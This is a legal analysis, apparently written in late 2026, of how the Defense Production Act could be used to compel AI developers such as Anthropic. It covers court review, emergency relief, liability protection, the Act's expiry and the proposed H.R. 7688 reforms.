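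Courts can decide urgent cases quickly. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman less than eight weeks after he ordered the seizure of the steel mills. But Anthropic waited more than five months for a district court's judgment on its supply-chain designation. An order for three months of model access could expire before the court reached judgment, so the ruling on emergency relief might decide the case in practice.

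### Whether ordinary court review is available

The developer would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The act lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority.

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4559, *Public participation in rulemaking*) contains a narrow exemption from the APA. It exempts "any regulation issued under this chapter" from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, which contain the APA's rules on agency procedure. It doesn't mention sections 701 through 706, which cover court review. A rated order to a single company also isn't a regulation in the usual sense.

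Before 1992, section 709 excluded all "functions exercised under this chapter" from the APA, apart from one provision on public information. Congress replaced that exclusion with the present one, so an argument that section 709 still blocks court review would rely on words that Congress removed. Under the current text, ordinary APA review is available against an order from Commerce.

The court's review may be limited, however. The APA doesn't let courts review decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that exception to a law that let the CIA's director dismiss employees whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. Section 101 similarly lets the president act when he "shall deem" an allocation necessary or appropriate. A judge would therefore probably refuse to decide whether the Pentagon needs Claude, but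 could still decide whether section 101 covers this kind of demand. In *Webster*, the Court also let the employee pursue his constitutional claims.

A president could avoid the APA by issuing the order himself, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't an agency. The developer could then sue the officials carrying out the order for exceeding their statutory authority, as the steel companies sued the Secretary of Commerce in 1952. Such a suit is harder to win than an APA challenge, because it succeeds only in extreme cases, as the Court emphasized in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A demand for the outright transfer of model weights might qualify, but a dispute over a contract clause probably wouldn't. The developer could also still bring constitutional claims.

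The developer doesn't have to complete Commerce's appeal process before it sues under the APA. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company can skip an agency appeal unless a statute requires it, or the agency's rules both require it and suspend the decision during the appeal. Commerce's rules allow an appeal but don't require one, and they keep the order in force during it. But if the developer asks Commerce for relief, the government may argue that the court should wait for Commerce's final answer.

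Section 709 also requires Commerce to allow at least 30 days for public comment on new regulations, unless officials find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make this impracticable and issue a temporary regulation. The black mass rule was temporary and was due to take effect 21 days after publication, while BIS was still inviting comments. A developer could challenge a similar rule on AI models if the urgency looked doubtful. But winning on that ground might only delay the restriction, because Commerce could collect comments and reissue it.

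### The test for an emergency stay

A judge deciding whether to suspend an order would usually apply the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The developer must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that suspending the order is in the public interest. A similar test applies if the losing side seeks a stay pending appeal. The Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that the balance of hardships and the public interest merge when the government is the opposing party.

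In *Winter*, environmental groups sought to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales, and a lower court imposed some limits. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed ones, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the groups' interests even if they had shown irreparable harm. A developer asking a judge to suspend a Pentagon order would have to overcome the same deference to military judgment.

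Irreparable harm is easiest to prove if the government demands a copy of the weights, because a judge can't make people forget what they learned from the copy. A developer ordered to supply its model for surveillance could argue that money paid later wouldn't undo the surveillance, though the government would answer that the harm falls on the people being watched, not the developer. A violation of the developer's own free speech rights would more clearly qualify, since courts generally treat even a short loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable.

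An ordinary priority order would be much harder to stop, because the developer would mainly lose money from other customers, and judges don't usually consider that kind of loss irreparable. The developer could argue that it may be unable to recover the money from the government, an argument some courts accept. It could also show that customers were leaving permanently.

The developer may have to post a bond to cover the cost if the court wrongly suspends the order. Section 706 exempts only the government from posting a bond.

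### When customers or injured people sue

Obeying an order may mean breaking contracts with other customers. Section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects a company from damages or penalties for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if the order turns out to be invalid, and the priorities regulation repeats this protection. A developer can therefore obey an order while it sues, and it will not have to compensate those customers even if it wins.

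If a rated order forces a developer to take 15 units of capacity from a hospital chain, the chain can't recover damages for those 15 units. But if the developer takes 25 and uses the extra 10 to train its next model, it would have to defend against an ordinary breach of contract claim for those 10. Section 707 also doesn't stop the chain from moving its business elsewhere. A foreign customer might sue in its own country, where a court might not recognize section 707's protection.

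The protection is less certain if a company gives in to government pressure without a formal order. That was the dispute in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern sued over the late delivery of about 90 jets in the 1960s. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, saying officials had informally asked it and its suppliers to put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

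A federal appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that the manufacturer could rely on section 707 even though the government had made only informal requests, because officials had used those requests in place of their formal powers under the Act. The manufacturer still had to prove that the military work caused its delays.

*Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), from the same appeals court, is less encouraging for a company that relies on informal pressure. Workers and their families sued Tyson over Covid-19 infections at its Texas meat plants. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had kept the plants open under federal direction. In April 2020, President Trump had given the Secretary of Agriculture power to use the Act to keep meat plants running. The court found that officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered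 it to, and sent the cases back to state court.

*Glenn* was about which court should hear the cases, so it didn't overrule *Eastern* on section 707. The facts also differed, because officials in *Eastern* had asked the aircraft industry for something they could have demanded through priority ratings, while Tyson couldn't point to an instruction it had to obey. A developer that gives the Pentagon extra capacity after a phone call could rely on *Eastern*, but it would be safer with a rated order. If it cut off a customer simply to please officials, its case would look more like Tyson's.

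Section 707 may not help if the government's use of the model injures someone. In the 1960s, two chemical companies, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under contracts the government imposed through the Act. Veterans later sued over their illnesses, and the manufacturers settled. Hercules paid nearly $19 million and Thompson about $3 million. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the two companies sought reimbursement from the government.

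The Supreme Court refused, holding that section 707 provides a defense against liability but no promise to repay companies that end up paying anyway. The court didn't decide whether the defense covers claims by injured people as well as those by disappointed customers. Baker doubts that it extends to injured people's claims.

A developer might have another defense under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some design claims if the government had approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. That test suits a helicopter part better than an AI model, because a developer may be unable to specify in advance how a retrained model will behave. The developer would have more reason than Hercules did to ask for a written promise of indemnity before performing.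 Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute on defense contracts, lets the government make such promises for unusually hazardous work.

### The threat as leverage

Officials may not need to issue an order to get what they want. Baker has written that having a legal power available can sometimes give the government enough leverage to reach a result through consultation. The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behavior.

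The threat of an order under the Defense Production Act didn't make Anthropic drop its two exclusions, and no order followed. Rather than give in to the threat, the company could have complied with an order and immediately challenged it in court. A company willing to litigate may therefore have less to fear from the threat of an order with doubtful legal support than it first appears.

The episode is imperfect evidence of how a developer would respond to the Act alone, because Hegseth also threatened to cut Anthropic off from defense work. The company refused despite both threats, so it might also have resisted the Act by itself, but no one can tell how much weight it gave to each. The government carried out the threat to exclude Anthropic, which suggests that officials found exclusion easier or more useful than compulsion, though it doesn't prove that they thought an order would fail.

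Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, and Rozenshtein notes that xAI had done so even for classified work. This is weak evidence that the threat works, because those companies had agreed before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic became public, and they may have wanted the business or had no objection to the terms.

Successful threats are also harder to see than failed ones. If a developer changes a contract after a call from the Pentagon, neither side has much reason to announce it. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a threat can fail against a company with money, lawyers and a public position to defend. A startup that depends on one government contract might give in to the same threat, especially if its investors don't want a lawsuit.

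Officials also risk losing leverage if they carry out a threat to issue an order. A court ruling that the Act can't be used to rewrite usage restrictions would help every developer. Officials can keep that question open by not issuing the order, so they have a reason to threaten one even when they would rather not defend it in court.

A developer would struggle to get a court to block a threat to use the Defense Production Act, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows lawsuits only over final decisions. The First Amendment may provide another basis for a lawsuit. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. A developer relying on that ruling would have to persuade a judge that officials were targeting its speech, and the government would argue that it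 was only negotiating a contract.

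## When the powers expire and how Congress may change them

An order to an AI developer can also lose its legal basis, because most of the Act is temporary. As of mid-November 2026, the powers to place priority orders, allocate supplies and demand information were due to expire on December 11.

### What expires and what stays

Section 717 (50 U.S.C. 4564), the sunset clause, ends Titles I, III and VII on a set date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that stay in force:

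- section 104, which limits wage and price controls and compelled help with chemical and biological warfare
- section 707, which protects companies from damages when they comply with an order
- section 708, on voluntary agreements between companies
- section 721, on reviews of foreign investment

None of these lets an official order access to a model, allocate chips or send a survey. The criminal penalties and the government's special power to seek injunctions expire too.

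The end date of the reporting power is less certain. Section 705 grants the power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward, but section 717 ends Title VII without exempting section 705. Commerce could argue that the two-year clause would be pointless if the power ended when Title VII did. A developer would answer that Congress listed the exceptions and did not include section 705. A court could reconcile the two sections by letting officials finish existing inquiries but not start new ones.

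### Recent lapses and extensions

The 2019 defense authorization act extended the Defense Production Act for several years. Congress has since passed much shorter extensions. It let the powers lapse in October 2025 and revived them in November, but only until January 30, 2026. In December, the annual defense authorization act extended them until September 30, 2026. Without that extension, the priorities power would have expired 25 days before Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic.

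The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, moves the expiration date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. It changes nothing else in the Defense Production Act, according to Section 2004 of the Senate text that the House took up on September 1 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the powers did not lapse this time.

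By mid-November, Congress had not finished the defense authorization or Pentagon spending bills, the two most likely to carry another extension. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes both as unresolved, with disputes over total spending and military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* notes that few working days remained before December 11, when government funding also runs out. Another short extension would continue the powers without settling any dispute about AI.

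### Orders already placed when the Act lapses

Under section 717(c), expiry does not affect the carrying out of contracts, commitments or other obligations made under the Act beforehand. A developer that accepted a rated order in November would therefore still have to provide the access it had promised.

The developer might no longer have to put that order first. It could argue that the contract survives but the duty to favor it came from section 101, which has expired. The government would reply that carrying out a rated contract includes honoring its rating. The government's reading seems better, because the buyer and the developer agreed on delivery dates with the rating in place.

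An order is much weaker if the developer hasn't accepted it when the Act lapses. For example, a developer that receives a DO order on December 1, 2026 has 15 working days, until December 22, to answer. If the Act lapses on December 11, the developer could refuse after that date because it hasn't accepted the order and the government can no longer make it do so.

An allocation order isn't a contract, so if Commerce had told a developer to hold 20,000 chips for future rated orders, the developer would have a good argument that it could release them when the Act lapsed. Commerce's August 2026 order on tungsten scrap and black mass could test this argument, because it is meant to restrict sales for a year.

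The confidentiality clause that protects survey answers is part of section 705, so it could lapse too. Developers would still have some protection, because the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

Under a general federal law (1 U.S.C. 109), the expiry of a temporary statute doesn't cancel penalties already incurred unless the statute expressly provides for that. An executive who willfully defied a Defense Production Act order before the powers lapsed could therefore still face charges afterward.

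If the Act lapses, the government can still order military goods under other laws. The Act had lapsed when the United States was preparing for the Gulf War, so on January 8, 1991, nine days before the air campaign began, President George H.W. Bush delegated similar powers under the Selective Service Act and related statutes. The Selective Service Act doesn't mention services, so during a lapse it would be more useful for getting chips than for getting access to a model.

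Waiting for the powers to lapse is risky for a developer. The 2025 lapse ended within weeks, and once Congress revives the powers, an official can issue the order again.

### Priority and allocation orders under the House bill

The main proposal to rewrite the Act is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Members of both parties introduced it on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031.

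H.R. 7688 is further from passage than the vote makes it look. On August 13, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reported that no senator had introduced a companion bill. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to deem an order "necessary" for the national defense. If the Pentagon demanded Claude again, Anthropic could rely more on Trump's statement that the country didn't need its technology. But the bill would keep the word "deem", and courts would probably still defer to the president's judgment about what the military needs.

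The bill would also restrict section 101(b), which covers control of the general civilian market. The president could exercise that control only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The control could last up to a year, and the president could extend it once, by up to 180 days, if he reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

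The bill's emergency condition appears only in the subsection on the civilian market, so the text doesn't support the Congressional Research Service's reading that the condition applies to every use of Title I. Under that reading, the Pentagon couldn't send a developer any rated order without a declared emergency.

Even where the condition applies, a president could often meet it. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have renewed it. An official who wanted to ration AI chips to defend against foreign hackers could try to rely on that declaration. The bill also leaves services out of section 101(b), so the government might still be able to allocate access to models without an emergency or a shortage.

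Another clause could hurt developers more than these limits help them. It would let agencies with delegated section 101 powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. A developer's main grounds for rejecting a rated order, including its regularly established terms of sale, come from a regulation. Commerce can already override a rejection, but this clause would give it and the other agencies express statutory support for setting such rules aside.

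The waiver uses the definition of critical technologies from the foreign investment rules, which mostly covers items under export control. Advanced AI chips are already on Commerce's control list. A model would qualify only if the government had placed it or its weights under controls that the definition covers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill doesn't define "relevant" in a similar waiver for federal financing. A developer could argue that waiving its terms of sale would change what the government is buying rather than speed up the purchase, as waiving a deadline would.

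The bill doesn't settle the disputes that matter most to developers, which are over whether the government can remove usage restrictions, whether a company must supply a product it has never made, and whether model weights count as materials.

### Information, penalties and lawsuits under the House bill

The bill would narrow the reporting power. It would strike "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, leaving only "necessary", and would require information for industry studies to be "essential" to them.

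A developer would then have a better case against questions with a weak link to defense supply, such as how its chatbot responds to a teenager in distress. The government could still justify asking how many chips the developer has or how a model the government wants to buy performs in security tests. A broad system like Biden's would be harder to defend, especially for models that no agency planned to buy.

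A separate change would add public health emergency preparedness and response to the Act's definition of national defense. Officials could then more easily order a model for tracking an outbreak, or ask whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The change would add little authority to ask about hacking, because the existing language on critical infrastructure already supports those questions.

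The bill would forbid using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information that could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment or unfairness if disclosed. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a developer could use this ban to resist a demand for identifiable users' conversations. It would still have to provide totals and test scores.

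The maximum fines for disobeying an order or withholding information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and the prison terms would stay the same. The higher fines would make almost no practical difference, because general sentencing law already allows fines at least that large.

A change to where challenges are heard could matter more. Anyone challenging an action under the Act would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so a developer could no longer turn to the California district court that ruled for Anthropic in August. Going straight to an appeals court could save months, but appeals courts usually work from the agency's written record, so a developer would have less chance to question officials under oath about their motives. The restriction covers suits that challenge the government's actions, so a developer could probably still defend itself in a district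 court if the government sued first.

H.R. 7688 mentions AI only once. It would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the committee that coordinates the Act and require it to consider including "artificial intelligence and robotics" in its definition of covered technology. The subcommittee would study how such technology could help agencies and industries but would have no power over developers.

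Agencies would also have to list every priority rating and allocation in an annual report. Congress could then see whether the Pentagon had placed rated orders with AI companies, which is hard to find out now. The report would cover actions taken, so it probably wouldn't show a threat like Hegseth's that never led to an order.

### Where the reformers disagree

Grabow calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and objects to presidents of both parties using it to subsidize favored industries. The Cato Institute, which published his essay, wants to narrow the Act to defense production, as does the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending.

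That would make it harder to use the Act for general AI safety reports. It would do less to protect a developer in Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon wanted Claude for military work. Much would depend on what Congress meant by "production". A model that sorts intelligence reports might fall outside the Act if the term covered only making weapons and equipment, but if it covered everything the armed forces buy, Hegseth could still have made the same threat.

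Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim want to keep the Act strong but stop officials from using it as a threat. The government could still order ventilators in a pandemic, for example. However, an official who may lawfully compel a contract can always mention that power during negotiations. Congress could address this by forbidding orders that rewrite a supplier's usage restrictions, since officials can't credibly threaten to issue orders that the law clearly prohibits.

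Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to a contest between the Pentagon and a company. This proposal addresses the Anthropic dispute most directly. If Congress restricted the use of AI to assemble Americans' movements and browsing records, a promise of "all lawful uses" would no longer cover what Amodei feared. If Congress expressly allowed that use, Anthropic could still object, but it would be harder to argue that the law hadn't caught up. The annual defense authorization bill would be a natural place for such rules. It was still under negotiation in the fall, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

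Bullock and Christoph Winter, his colleague at the Institute for Law & AI, want to strengthen the government's power to obtain information from AI developers, while H.R. 7688 would weaken that power under section 705. Bullock and Winter's approach could give officials better evidence before they decide whether to regulate, but it wouldn't settle what the Pentagon may do with a model it has bought.

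Several of these proposals could fit into one law. Congress could strengthen reporting, set rules for military AI and forbid orders that change usage restrictions, while keeping the power to put urgent orders first. The proposals differ mainly on how much power a president should have before Congress has decided the purpose of that power. Cato and the National Taxpayers Union want to give the president less, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to make the main choices about military AI. Warren and Kim would leave the president strong emergency powers. Winter and Bullock would give the government more power to ask for information before anyone knows which information will matter.

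The midterm elections may give the senators' position more weight. Democrats are set to control both chambers in the next Congress, and Warren, as the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Act.
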